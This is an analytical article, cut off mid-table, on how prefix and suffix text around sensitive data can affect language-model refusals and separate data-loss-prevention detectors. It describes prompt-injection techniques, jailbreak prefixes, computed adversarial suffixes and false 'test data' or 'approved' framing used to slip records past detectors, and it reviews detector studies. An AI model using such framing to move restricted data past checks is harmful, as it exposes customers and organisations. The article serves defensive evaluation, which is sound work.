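# Prefix and suffix injection attacks on the detection of sensitive data by language models

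## How added text can affect a model's refusals and a separate detector

A prefix or suffix injection attack on the detection of sensitive data tries to move restricted information through a system built on a language model by adding words before or after the information without changing it. Sensitive data means anything that a policy restricts, such as passwords, access keys, personal data or confidential business material. Organisations use data loss prevention (DLP) controls to stop such data from leaving the places where policy permits it. The model may refuse the attacker's request because its training or instructions forbid it, and a detector, which is a separate program or model, may inspect the text and allow, block or redact it.

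Researchers have studied parts of this problem by testing injection filters on emails, model judges on harmful text, and layered safeguards on forbidden requests. No published study appears to have placed fixed text around sensitive data and recorded both the model's refusals and a separate detector's results on the same items. Readers therefore have to infer the size of the combined effect from related experiments.

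### The path of one record

Suppose a bank's record on a customer, Dana Holt, contains her address, date of birth, account number and a note that she fell behind on a loan after a divorce. An employee pastes the record into the bank's AI assistant and asks for a summary to email to someone outside the bank.

An input detector first checks the prompt and may let it through, replace the account number with a placeholder, or block it. The main model receives what remains, along with the bank developers' instructions, and either answers or refuses. An output detector then checks the answer before it goes to the employee or to the tool that sends the email. NVIDIA's *How Guardrails Work*, the documentation of a toolkit for such systems, describes the same arrangement, with personal data masked before the model and sensitive data removed after it. The enterprise system in *SafeGPT* (2026) also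 checks both the prompt and the answer. Its input check matters most when the model belongs to another company, because a disclosure in the prompt cannot be undone, even if the answer is harmless.

Added text affects some of these checks more than others. *SafeGPT*'s input check first looks for well-defined patterns, then uses a model that recognises sensitive names from the wording around them, and finally compares the text with the company's own documents. An account number has a fixed form, so a pattern rule can match it whatever text comes before or after it. A detector can recognise the note about the divorce only from its meaning and context, and an attacker can supply context. The output detector checks only the answer, so words in the prompt affect it only if the model repeats them or changes its answer because of them.

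Refusal is the least predictable of these obstacles. A bank's assistant routinely handles customer records and would be useless if it refused every request involving them. Whether it should refuse depends on who is asking and where the result is going, and the model can often infer both only from the text it is given.

### Who adds the text, and what they want

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers on AI systems partly by what they control. The employee has what NIST calls query access because they write the prompt themselves. They already hold Dana Holt's record and want to send it out, so they need the input detector to let it through, the model to carry out the request and, if the answer repeats the record, the output detector to let it through too. The employee may be a thief, or may just be in a hurry to finish a blocked task, and would look for a wording that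 works in either case.

Prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that the model treats as an instruction. An outsider who wants a record they do not have can use indirect prompt injection. They plant text in something the assistant will later read, such as a support ticket or a web page, hoping that the model will fetch the record and put it where they can see it. NIST calls the ability to plant text in this way resource control. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it.

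The employee can place text directly before and after the record. Text before it is a prefix, text after it is a suffix, and a template is fixed wording with a slot for the data. Once an employee has a template that works, they can reuse it for a thousand records without writing anything new. The outsider's text appears alongside the record only when the system loads the outsider's document and the record into the same input. An employee also sees each refusal and can reword the text, while an outsider may never learn what happened. David C expects attackers to need practice runs and recommends that defenders log failed tool calls to catch an attack while the attacker is still refining it.

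### Three techniques with similar names

Researchers use "prefix" and "suffix" for techniques that work differently, so a result about one technique may not hold for another.

*Context around the data* is ordinary prose that changes what the data appear to be or why someone is sending them. A heading might present Dana Holt's record as invented test data, and a remark below the record might mention an approval. This technique matters most for templates around sensitive data.

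Many security papers use "prefix injection" to mean instructing a model to begin its reply in a prescribed way. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early analysis of how safety training fails, introduced the name. The prefix is part of the model's reply. A language model chooses each word based on the words already written, so it is unlikely to refuse once its reply has opened with agreement. NIST lists the technique under the same name, as does *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025), which used it in prompts meant to extract an application's hidden instructions. Those prompts placed the instruction both before and after the request, which makes the name even more confusing. The technique does not apply to a classifier that returns only a score, because it requires a model that writes a reply.

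*A computed string* is found by a search algorithm. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes one that adjusted a string of tokens, the word fragments a model processes, until the model complied with many different requests that ended with the string. Some of the strings also worked on models whose internals the researchers could not see. Once found, such a suffix can be reused like a template, but finding it requires computation on a model, while a template only has to be written.

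*Jailbroken* and the work on computed suffixes both date from July 2023. Developers have had more than three years to train against the published forms of these attacks, so the original success rates are out of date, though the terms are still in use. Disguising the data itself, for example by encoding it, is a different attack. The usual defence is normalisation, which converts input to a standard form before a detector checks it.

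### Why words around the data can change a verdict

The most basic reason added text can affect a language model is that instructions and data share one input. The model receives a single sequence and predicts what comes next, and a sentence in a customer's file is as much a part of that sequence as the developer's rules. A database, by contrast, keeps a query apart from the values that fill it. David C points out that this separation allowed developers to fix SQL injection, an older attack in which a value runs as a command.

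*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines this formally. An application joins an instruction *s* to data *x* and passes both to a model *f*, which returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*), where ⊕ joins two strings in order. The attacker cannot change *s* but replaces *x* with altered data *x̃*, so the model returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x̃*). Under the paper's Definition 1, a prompt injection attack modifies the data so that the application accomplishes an "injected task" chosen by the attacker instead of the "target task" the user wanted. For Dana Holt's record *r*, with prefix *a* and suffix *b*, the altered data are *x̃* = *a* ⊕ *r* ⊕ *b*.

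One of their examples comes close to data loss prevention (DLP). A spam filter built on a language model is instructed to label a post, and the spammer adds text to the post to make the filter label it "non-spam". A detector of sensitive text is exposed to the same attack if it is a language model that takes its instruction and the suspect text in one input.

Detectors also use context as evidence, and often they should. A card number in a software test file, for example, is usually fake, and blocking it wastes people's time. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), which concerns systems that retrieve documents before answering, tests detectors on pairs of cases that contain the same sentence in different contexts, one harmless and one malicious. A small model trained to use the context labelled both cases correctly in 75.0% of pairs.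 The best detector that ignored context, a classifier from the company ProtectAI, scored 54.2%. Meta's Prompt Guard scored 9.2% because it flagged most of the harmless cases too. The pairs contain injected instructions and no customer records, but the trade-off should be much the same. A detector that uses context does better on honest text, but its verdict then depends on words that an attacker may have written.

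The remaining reason is that a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it recalculates at each layer using other tokens in the input. The model can therefore represent the digits of an account number differently under a heading about test data than under one about overdue loans. In most chat models, a token's representation depends only on that token and those before it, so a prefix can change how the model represents the record, while a suffix can affect only what the model computes afterwards, including its verdict. Many smaller classifiers use the tokens on both sides, so a suffix can also change how they represent the record.

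*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) examines jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's refusals, on Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected model from 2023. One of the safeguards tested was a simple classifier of the model's internal activations. It distinguished harmful from harmless prompts well, with an AUROC of 0.93 (the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing). Yet it blocked none of the attacked prompts, because the attack had moved their scores into the range of harmless ones. One of the attacks placed fluent sentences, selected by a search from a pool of thirty, in front of an unchanged request. The search had access to the safeguard's scores, which an employee at a bank would not have. Added length does not always explain such shifts. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), coherent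 surrounding text drove one injection detector's score towards zero, while neutral padding of equal length did not.

### Commands and false claims

Added text can command a detector to do something other than its job or to return a particular label. It can also make a false claim about the data, such as that the customer does not exist or that a manager has approved the transfer. In that case, the detector still classifies the data, but bases its decision on the false claim.

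Under Liu and colleagues' definition, a command is a clear case of prompt injection, but a false claim fits badly because no injected task has replaced the target task. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) prefer a wider notion based on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its context, including who sends it, who receives it and under what authority. On their account, many attacks give false information about one of these, which would make the action appropriate if it were true. Their account explains more, but the narrower definition seems more practical for choosing defences, because a filter can search a text for commands but cannot tell from the text whether a claim is true.

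Commands work on model judges, at least on older ones. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 papers, summarises an experiment by Maloyan and Namiot in which several kinds of injected text succeeded 50–68% of the time on average against open models, and 27–44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The judges rated the quality of text and code, and did not look for sensitive data. Attacks on the judge's own instructions succeeded more often than attacks by the author of the judged content, by 15 percentage points on average. Neither the employee nor the outsider can normally rewrite the detector's instructions, so a success rate that combines both kinds of attack probably overstates how often either would succeed.

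To test detectors on claims, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in only one clause. In one version, the clause asserted an authority, such as a company policy or an earlier agreement, and in the other it made a neutral remark. Neither version contained the command vocabulary that injection filters are trained to detect. Prompt Guard distinguished the versions with an AUROC of 0.43 and its successor, Prompt Guard 2, with 0.59, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

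That is good evidence that these filters do not respond to a claim of authority, but weaker evidence that such a claim changes what a model does. When the user had authorised only reading, Llama-3.3-70B sent a reply to 54.0% of the emails with the claim and to 49.8% of those without it. It should have sent no replies in either case, so most of the failures were not due to the claim.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this sort without blocking some legitimate flows. If approval would make a transfer proper, an attacker can always claim that it was given, and a defender who rejects all such claims will also block the true ones. The argument is strongest when the verdict rests on the text alone. A bank can check an approval against its own records, or adopt a rule that account numbers never leave by this route, approved or not. Either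 measure keeps the attacker's sentence from deciding the outcome, though the check takes engineering work and the strict rule blocks some legitimate transfers.

### When two checks miss the same item

A check's miss rate is the share of sensitive items it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. A detector that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero, so each rate means little without the other. Experiments on added text also count flips, which are changes of verdict on the same content when only the added text differs. They compare these flips with the noise floor, the rate at which a detector's verdict changes when it is run again on an identical input.

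Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main model fails to refuse 10% of 1,000 sensitive items and the detector fails to flag 5%. An item gets out only if both miss it, so if the misses are independent, 5 items get out. If a template raises both miss rates to 20% and the misses are still independent, 40 items get out, eight times as many, even though each check still catches 80% of the items. If both checks miss the same 20%, 200 items get out.

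Alotaibi and Ahmed give a formula for the cases in between. If the miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the misses have correlation *ρ*, the joint miss rate is *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1−*p*₁)*p*₂(1−*p*₂)). People usually justify stacking safeguards by multiplying the miss rates, which assumes that *ρ* is zero.

Yang (2026) measured correlations in a related setting in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, running a set of pattern rules and four language-model judges on 1,119 labelled actions that an AI agent might propose. Of these, 560 should have been blocked. The rules missed 13.4% of the 560 and one judge missed 10.5%. Both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, both missed 5.2%, compared with an expected 1.1%. When Yang counted a referral to a human as a miss, the median correlation was 0.014 between a judge and the rules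 and 0.43 between two judges. Applying those correlations to the invented example gives the following numbers of escaped items per 1,000.

| Correlation of misses | No template (10% and 5%) | Template (20% and 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, independent | 5 | 40 |
| 0.014, as for rules and a judge | 6 | 42 |
| 0.43, as for two judges | 33 | 109 |
| Highest possible | 50 | 200 |

A main model guarded by another language model is presumably closer to the pair of judges, and one guarded by pattern rules is closer to the mixed pair. Yang tested proposed actions, with no attacker adapting to the checks, so the middle rows are only a rough guide to sensitive data. A template could well raise the correlation, since the same words act on both checks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also warns that a judge from the same model family as the model it guards tends to fail on the same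 input. Pattern rules are limited by their coverage. On a collection of cases from a field that the rules did not target, Yang's rule set missed 52.9%.

A second check also adds false positives. If an input detector and an output detector each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests, independently, together they block almost 4%. In practice, the combined rate can be higher than calculated. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated a combined false refusal rate of 0.60 from separate measurements of their safeguards, but the rate was 0.83 when they ran the safeguards together.

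All of these rates depend on the attacker. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, can often succeed where fixed attacks rarely do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian report that fixed attacks defeated an email assistant less than 1% of the time, while a procedure that kept revising the context succeeded 96.7% of the time. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, a guard model cut the success rate of one adaptive attack from 0.74 to 0.03, but let through 0.19 of a different adaptive attack that had a thirtieth of the search budget. The 20% miss rate in the invented example is likewise for a single template, and an employee who can see which records are blocked can try another.

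## A detector that applies a written policy to prompts for coding agents

AI coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, write and change software in response to requests in ordinary language. Developers paste configuration files and error messages into those requests, and the pasted text sometimes contains a working password. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a detector for such prompts. A language model reads a company's policy, written in plain text, and then the developer's prompt, and decides whether the prompt may go to the coding agent.

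Commands or false claims in added text could mislead a detector that applies a written policy. PolicyGuard is a useful case because its policy has rules against both.

### How PolicyGuard reaches a verdict

The policy is 106 lines long, or about 1,200 tokens. It defines eight categories of content to stop, among them login secrets, personal data, proprietary code and prompt injection. It also includes decision rules and 12 worked examples. The policy goes in the system prompt, the part of the input that holds the operator's instructions, and the developer's prompt goes in the user's message. The model returns a verdict of allow, block or review, and any categories that apply. A company can change what the detector stops by editing the policy, without retraining the model. Park and colleagues spent about 15 minutes revising theirs and added ten lines.

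The policy includes an instruction to treat the user's message solely as content to classify and never to follow instructions inside it. This instruction is only text in the same input as the message, so it can make the model less likely to obey an attacker's commands but cannot prevent it from doing so.

To counter false claims, Park and colleagues added a rule during revision that the model should block a prompt that presents its contents as a test or a hypothetical but contains a credential in a real format. Another rule extends this to actual test credentials that follow a real format. Under these rules, the developer's description of a key should not affect the verdict.

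But these explicit protections against false claims mainly cover credentials, which a simpler detector could often catch by their fixed formats. They do not cover the note about Dana Holt's divorce, which has no fixed format. For material like that, the model has to decide whether the content is clearly restricted, and should choose review if the answer depends on missing context. A heading that calls the record invented appears to supply that context, and the policy allows obviously synthetic values.

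PolicyGuard is also designed to block the prompt on any error, such as a service failure, a wait of more than ten seconds or a malformed answer. An attacker therefore gains nothing by adding text that only makes the model's answer malformed. In the main experiment, however, the model formatted its answers correctly for only 834 of 927 prompts, and Park and colleagues used a fallback parser to extract verdicts from the other 93. If they had blocked all 93, and if malformed answers were as common for harmless prompts as for sensitive ones, the false positive rate would have been about 13% instead of 3%. The parser keeps the system usable, but it accepts answers that the stated design would reject.

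### What the experiment measured

Companies rarely release the prompts their developers send to coding agents, so Park and colleagues generated 2,000 synthetic prompts, 60% of them in English and 34% in Korean. The detector was supposed to stop 982 of these: 412 with credentials or personal data, 298 with confidential business information, and 272 with injections meant to manipulate the detector. The other 1,018 were harmless.

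The researchers wrote the policy using 421 of the prompts, revised it against another 435, then froze it and tested it on two unseen sets of 217 and 927. Prompts generated from the same pattern differed only in names or values, so the researchers excluded from the test sets any family of patterns they had used to write the policy. Otherwise, the policy could have scored well on near copies of the prompts used to write it. The researchers call these patterns templates, meaning patterns for producing test data, not the reusable wording that an attacker puts around a record.

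On the set of 927 prompts, the detector stopped 355 of the 368 it should have stopped (96.5%) and wrongly blocked 17 of the 559 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 3.0%. A "review" verdict counts as stopping the prompt, but fewer than 2% of verdicts were "review".

The detector made no errors on the set of 217 prompts, which Park and colleagues take as strong evidence that they had not fitted the policy too closely to their own examples. But at the larger set's error rate, 217 prompts should produce about seven errors, and if errors are independent, the chance of seeing none is below one in a thousand. The smaller set was probably easier, so the larger one is the better guide to the detector's accuracy.

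The content of the policy made a large difference. When a one-line instruction replaced the policy, the same model stopped only 60.1% of the prompts it should have stopped, with a false positive rate of 1.6%. When irrelevant Wikipedia text of the same length replaced the policy, the model stopped 59.2%, and the false positive rate rose to 13.8%. Irrelevant text can evidently shift a detector's verdicts, although an employee cannot normally write in the part of the input where the researchers put it.

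Rewriting the policy in JSON, a structured data format, lowered the share of harmful prompts stopped to 92.7% and the false positive rate to 1.3%. Park and colleagues conclude that prose works better, but they report an accuracy of 90.7% for the JSON version, while those two rates imply about 96%. Perhaps they counted harmless prompts sent to review as errors in one calculation but not in the other.

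They also ran the same policy on three general-purpose models. The numbers missed by those three follow from the reported percentages.

| Model | Share stopped | Missed, out of 368 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (main model) | 96.5% | 13 | 3.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89.7% | 38 | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.4% | 50 | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 132 | 14.7% |

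Park and colleagues write in their abstract that the policy stops 86.4–96.5% across four models, but that range covers only the best three. It leaves out Llama 3.1 8B, although they give the full range in their discussion of limitations. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed more than the main model but also blocked fewer harmless prompts, so greater leniency may explain part of the difference. Llama missed more and also blocked more harmless prompts. A company that moves the policy to another model would have to test it again.

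Davis (2026) begins with much the same complaint about existing products in *Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat*, a study published in May by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Davis argues that most company DLP tools rely on keywords and fixed patterns, while recognising sensitive data takes context, and hypothesises that language models, "large and small", can classify such data well. PolicyGuard's results give this hypothesis mixed support for small models, since Ministral 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are about the same size but one missed more than three times as many prompts as the other.

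### What the headline rate leaves open

The 96.5% combines injection attempts with prompts that carry sensitive data. Park and colleagues planned to report a rate for each category but give only the combined one. Of the 13 prompts the detector missed, two were injection attempts, five referred to a credential without stating it, four contained confidential business information with no marking, and two contained details that become sensitive only in combination. If injection attempts make up 28% of the test set, as they do of the whole dataset, the detector stopped about 96% of the other prompts, so combining the categories hardly affected the result.

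The assumption may be wrong, however. When Park and colleagues removed the definition of injection from the policy, the share of prompts stopped fell by 46.8 percentage points, or about 172 of the 368. If only 28% of those prompts were injection attempts, missing all of them would lower the share by only 28 points. Perhaps the test set contained far more injection attempts than the dataset as a whole, in which case the rate for prompts with data might be nearer 94%. Or perhaps removing the definition also made the model miss prompts with data, which would mean that its verdicts on passwords depend partly on the definition of injection. A count for each category would show which explanation is right.

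The larger gap is that Park and colleagues do not report how many of the 368 prompts put a misleading description around real data, or how many of those the detector missed. They did no dedicated adversarial testing, and they acknowledge that a motivated attacker who knew the policy might get past the detector. The 3.5% miss rate is therefore most informative about developers who paste something by mistake. It probably understates what an employee could send out after having a few prompts blocked and trying other wordings.

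The five missed references to credentials, such as a request to use a production key from the company's vault, raise a separate problem. That request contains no secret for a detector to find, but an agent with access to the vault could fetch the key. PolicyGuard also judges each prompt without the earlier conversation. Because it inspects what the user submits, it would not see text an outsider planted in a file for the agent to open later.

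### Context as evidence and as a means of deception

Park and colleagues say they use a language model because the same string can be a live key or a placeholder, depending on the surrounding text. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), an account of a payments company's gateway to outside models, describes the same difficulty with dates and numbers.

A model that understood prompts better could avoid some of PolicyGuard's 17 false positives, but not all of them. Seven of the blocked prompts asked about procedures such as replacing old keys and contained no credentials. Three used Korean words that sound like a confidentiality marking, and two contained cautions that concerned no secret. Such a model could presumably have let these 12 prompts through safely, because they contained nothing to leak.

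The remaining five prompts contained realistic test values that were clearly labeled as such. The labels were true, but the detector could not verify them, and a developer could put the same label on a live key. Blocking these prompts may even have been correct under the policy's rule on test credentials. They made up just under 1% of the harmless prompts in the test, but the share blocked for this reason could be much higher in a codebase full of test files.

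Made-up figures can illustrate the trade-off between trusting such labels and ignoring them. Suppose a company's prompts contain 1,000 strings that look like keys, of which 100 are live and 900 come from documentation. A note calling the string an example accompanies 720 of the documentation keys and 2 of the live ones. A detector that allows any string with the note misses 2 live keys and wrongly blocks the 180 documentation keys without it. A detector that ignores the note misses no live keys but wrongly blocks all 900 documentation keys. Once employees learn to add the note to every live key, the first detector misses all 100.

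By Bayes's rule, the note was at first strong evidence that a key was only an example, because it was 40 times as common beside examples (80%) as beside live keys (2%). When people add the note to live keys at will, that ratio falls to about one and the note carries no information, but a detector tuned on honest text will still treat it as strong evidence.

Park and colleagues list false framing as a way to get past pattern-based filters. This seems backwards, because the detectors at risk are those that use context. Developers still have good reason to build context-based detectors. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, a 2026 paper on leaks between cooperating AI agents, pattern rules and a name recogniser found only 299 of 831 values (36.0%) whose sensitivity depended on context. In a small sample, a language-model judge found 39 of 40 sensitive items and flagged none of 20 harmless ones.

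*ReCoPII* (2026), a paper on masking personal data, reports a similar benefit. Training a system to use context removed most of the unnecessary masking that a detector alone produced under the same limit on leaks. With the four detectors that stayed within the limit, the system masked at most 5.04% of the mentions it should have kept and leaked at most 4.18% of those it should have masked.

*Argus* (2025), a system for finding secrets in code, shows how a detector can depend on an explanation. It gives pattern matches to a language model as clues. If the string alone does not settle whether a key is genuine, the model examines the surrounding text, which may include a note, true or false, that the key is a teaching example.

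One way to avoid the problem is to judge the string alone, so that the text around it cannot affect the result. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), which found real credentials in users' coding prompts, trained a classifier of this kind on 100,000 synthetic strings, half made to resemble real secrets and half placeholders. The classifier correctly labelled more than 99.6% of each kind in a separate set of synthetic strings. But the placeholders included easy cases, such as the word "password" and repeated patterns, so the result may not extend to example keys in documentation that copy a real format.

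Researchers also differ in how they distinguish secrets from placeholders. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) counts a payment service's key as a true secret even though the key contains the word "test", but treats a row of x's as a placeholder. OpenAI (2026) likewise checks whether its Privacy Filter, a detector that labels each token, mistakes placeholders in code for secrets. A company has to decide what it wants blocked before it can measure a detector's miss rate.

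A company can also check the label against a source outside the prompt. For example, the service that issued a key can often confirm whether it still works, but no such check exists for most confidential prose.

Another option is to make false positives less disruptive. The payments company's gateway can block a request, mask the sensitive parts, or replace each value with a realistic substitute and restore the original in the response. A developer who asks how to format a documentation key probably loses little if the model sees a different key, so the detector can ignore the label. This only helps with values the detector finds. The company does not treat DLP as a guarantee, and it also classifies the data each application uses and relies on contracts with its model providers.

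### The closest tests of text around sensitive data

A direct test would put the same misleading text around many sensitive items and count how many more of them a detector missed. No published study appears to have done this. The closest experiment tested the main model's behaviour, without a separate detector. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) inserted synthetic personal data into legal and medical documents and combined each document with one of six kinds of request. They checked whether the targeted data appeared word for word in the model's answer.

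How often the models leaked the data depended heavily on the type of request. On average, the models leaked it in 93.9% of cases when asked to paraphrase a document and 14.9% when the request was written as a structured database query. GPT-5 leaked it in 93.4% of the paraphrasing cases and in none of the database queries. Phi-4, a smaller Microsoft model, leaked it in 99.6% of cases when asked to paraphrase a document and 0.1% when asked to redact one. The best model overall, which the study lists as Claude-4.5, withheld the data in only 53.9% of cases.

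Deniz and colleagues attribute the difference to framing. They argue that a request to paraphrase looks harmless, while the format of a database query prompts the model to apply a privacy policy. That is plausible, but the requests also call for different answers. A faithful paraphrase of a patient's record will contain the patient's details, and whether this is a leak depends on who asked for it. The researchers also changed the task rather than adding a false claim about the data, so the difference between 14.9% and 93.9% is a poor estimate of what a template could achieve. It is still good evidence that refusals offer little protection when a request looks routine.

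*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) provides much of what a direct test of detectors would need. Its 13,427 synthetic records label each item of personal data as disclosed or not disclosed, and items in hypotheticals, examples and templates count as not disclosed. A detector that followed those labels would have to treat the framing as true, whereas PolicyGuard's rule is to disregard it for credentials. Vats and colleagues report how often detectors find items by form and level of sensitivity, but not by disclosure. Their software can also change one feature of a record, such as its format or subject area, while keeping the personal data fixed, but they leave that experiment to later work.

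PolicyGuard's dataset could support a direct test with modest effort, since about 710 of its prompts contain credentials, personal data or confidential information. Researchers could run each prompt several times unchanged to measure how often the verdict changes by chance, then add either a neutral sentence or a false claim of the same length and count the additional changes. They would also need to put the same sentences around harmless documentation samples, because a detector that blocked every mention of a test would otherwise look robust. The test would need many prompts, because even if the verdict changed on none of 300 independent prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an employee who sent a thousand records could get about ten of them through.

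## Personal-data detectors that label each token

Unlike PolicyGuard, many personal-data detectors have no written policy that a sentence in the prompt could undermine. They label each token that belongs to personal data, such as a name or phone number, and another program masks the labeled tokens. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, works this way. Its model card, which describes its design and tests, includes a rare measurement of how such a detector performs when the text misdescribes the data.

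### From text to labelled spans

Privacy Filter covers eight categories: names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The model computes 33 scores for each token. One is for background (nothing to mask), and each category has four, because a token can begin, continue or end an item, or be the whole item. A text of *T* tokens produces a table of *T* × 33 numbers. Triton AI, a service of the University of California San Diego, offers the model in this form and leaves the redaction to the caller.

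A decoder then turns the scores into spans, which are unbroken stretches of text with one category. OpenAI uses constrained Viterbi decoding, a method that finds the permitted sequence of labels *y*₁ … *y*_T with the highest total

start(*y*₁) + Σ *z*ₜ(*y*ₜ) + Σ move(*y*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ) + end(*y*_T),

where *z*ₜ(*y*ₜ) is the model's score for a label at token *t*, and the other terms score how a sequence starts, moves from label to label, and ends.

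In an invented example with the other terms at zero, "Dana" scores 3.0 as the beginning of a name, 1.0 as a complete name and 2.0 as background, while "Holt" scores 1.8 as the end of a name and 2.0 as background. The decoder compares the total scores of valid label sequences. Labeling "Dana Holt" as one name scores 4.8, both tokens as background 4.0, and only "Dana" as a name 3.0, so the filter marks the full name. Choosing the best label for each token separately would give the beginning of a name followed by background, which is impossible because a name that begins must also end.

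If a heading above the record raised each background score by 0.5, the background total would be 5.0 and the decoder would leave the name unmarked. The operator can adjust six settings to make the decoder mark more or less. Adding a bonus of 0.5 for starting an item would raise the full name's total to 5.3, so the decoder would mark it again, but it would also mark more harmless words.

### Why commands fail but context still matters

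When a sentence orders the filter to ignore a record, the filter only labels the tokens in that sentence too. It cannot carry out the order because it writes no reply and has no output that means "allow". An operator cannot instruct it in words either, because changing what it labels requires further training. But any added sentence, whether or not it is an order, contributes to the scores of nearby tokens and can change them.

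OpenAI measured how much the filter uses nearby words by testing about 1,200 short English examples in each of three forms: with a true description before the personal data, with one after it, and with none. Recall, the share of sensitive material that a detector finds, was 0.863 with the description first, 0.705 with it last and 0.584 without it. For phone numbers, the three figures were 0.919, 0.574 and 0.318. For email addresses, recall was 0.962 even without a description.

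Text after the data affects the labels, as expected of a model that reads in both directions, but it helped less than half as much as text before the data. This may be because the model learned to predict text from left to right before OpenAI converted it. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, since elsewhere in the model card OpenAI gives a different recall, 0.956, for what appears to be the same set of 1,181 examples with the description first. OpenAI may have scored them differently.

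Distance limits the effect. In each of the model's eight layers, a token can draw on the 128 tokens to either side. If every layer has this window, information can travel at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens before the scores are final. OpenAI tested examples in which an early sentence introduced a code word for an account number and the number came much later, and found that recall fell as the gap grew. OpenAI suggests that the training data contained too few such cases, but the window would also impose a limit. A false heading at the top of a long file should therefore have almost no effect on a record several pages below, and an employee would need to put the wording close to each record.

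Training data also affect how much a detector relies on context. *ReCoPII* compared classifiers that saw a whole document with those that saw only a value and its type. Seeing the whole document helped far more when the training examples came from ReCoPII's own method than when they followed SPY, an earlier collection of synthetic medical and legal questions. In the SPY-style data, the value and its type were enough for most decisions, so doing well on a benchmark like SPY doesn't necessarily show how a detector would respond to a misleading description.

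### False categories and unusual formats

OpenAI's test of misleading descriptions contains 178 examples in which the sentence links personal data to a harmless category, such as a game or a work of art. Nine other groups of examples put the data in unusual formats. In the table, precision is the share of marked material that was sensitive. The first row gives the filter's result on an ordinary benchmark.

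| Test | Examples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benchmark (PII-Masking-300k) | 47,728 | 0.940 | 0.980 |
| Harmless category | 178 | 0.728 | 0.687 |
| Unusual spacing | 270 | 0.699 | 0.631 |
| Look-alike characters | 247 | 0.824 | 0.907 |
| Line breaks inside the data | 219 | 0.453 | 0.812 |
| Digits written as words | 156 | 0.715 | 0.674 |
| Spelling alphabet | 115 | 0.273 | 0.694 |
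| Email and web symbols written out | 85 | 0.561 | 0.976 |
| Emoji in place of a word | 46 | 0.949 | 0.962 |
| Emoji in place of a symbol | 31 | 0.906 | 0.935 |
| Very short names | 24 | 0.885 | 0.958 |

The filter missed 31% of the data presented as harmless and 2% of the data in the benchmark. The false descriptions may not have caused all of this large gap. OpenAI did not run the same 178 items with a neutral or true description, and the benchmark contains different kinds of text. The filter also missed more of the bare values in the earlier test (42%) than of those with a false description, which would be odd if false descriptions always made detection worse. The mix of categories or the true clues in some of the misleading examples may explain that result. The sample is also small, and if each example contains one item, the recall of 0.687 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.75.

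A careful human reader would also have missed some of these cases. OpenAI writes that the context in these examples still reveals that the data might be personal, but one of its printed examples is just a 12-digit number with a harmless description. A detector that accepted the description would be relying on the only evidence available. The same problem arises with a truthfully labelled test key, and better training cannot solve it.

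The unusual formats disguise the data itself, which normalisation can sometimes undo. The harmless descriptions left the data unchanged, but recall was about as low with them as when digits were written in words.

Low precision matters less than it seems in some of these rows. For example, when line breaks split a web address that contained a person's name, the filter marked the name and missed the rest of the address. This counts as assigning the wrong category, but the filter would still have masked the most identifying part.

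The filter's handling of credentials involves the same tension as PolicyGuard's. OpenAI trained the filter to leave example keys and placeholders unmarked, so it may have learned to rely on words that call a key an example. On CredData, a collection of code with real and fake credentials, it found 96.5% of the tokens in real secrets, but about a quarter of the tokens it marked were not secrets. It seems to mark too much rather than too little, which would protect a real key that a nearby note falsely calls an example, but OpenAI did not test that case.

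### Ordinary noise in three kinds of detector

*Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, September 2026) compares three detectors that work differently. The language-processing library spaCy contains a model that labels tokens. Microsoft's Presidio combines pattern rules with a model for names and places. Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose language model, is prompted to write a list of the personal data it finds.

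The researchers made 100 tidy examples and 560 messy ones, 80 for each of seven kinds of shift: text without punctuation, casual conversation, ambiguous names (such as a person's name that is also a product name), abbreviations, several types of data run together, typos, and mixed languages. F1 in the table combines precision and recall in one number.

| System | F1, tidy | F1, messy | Recall, tidy | Recall, messy | Characteristic failure |
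|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy | 0.755 | 0.691 | 0.853 | 0.706 | Misses unfamiliar place names and absorbs neighbouring words into names |
| Presidio | 0.818 | 0.762 | 0.893 | 0.780 | Misses data in non-standard formats and marks stray numbers as dates |
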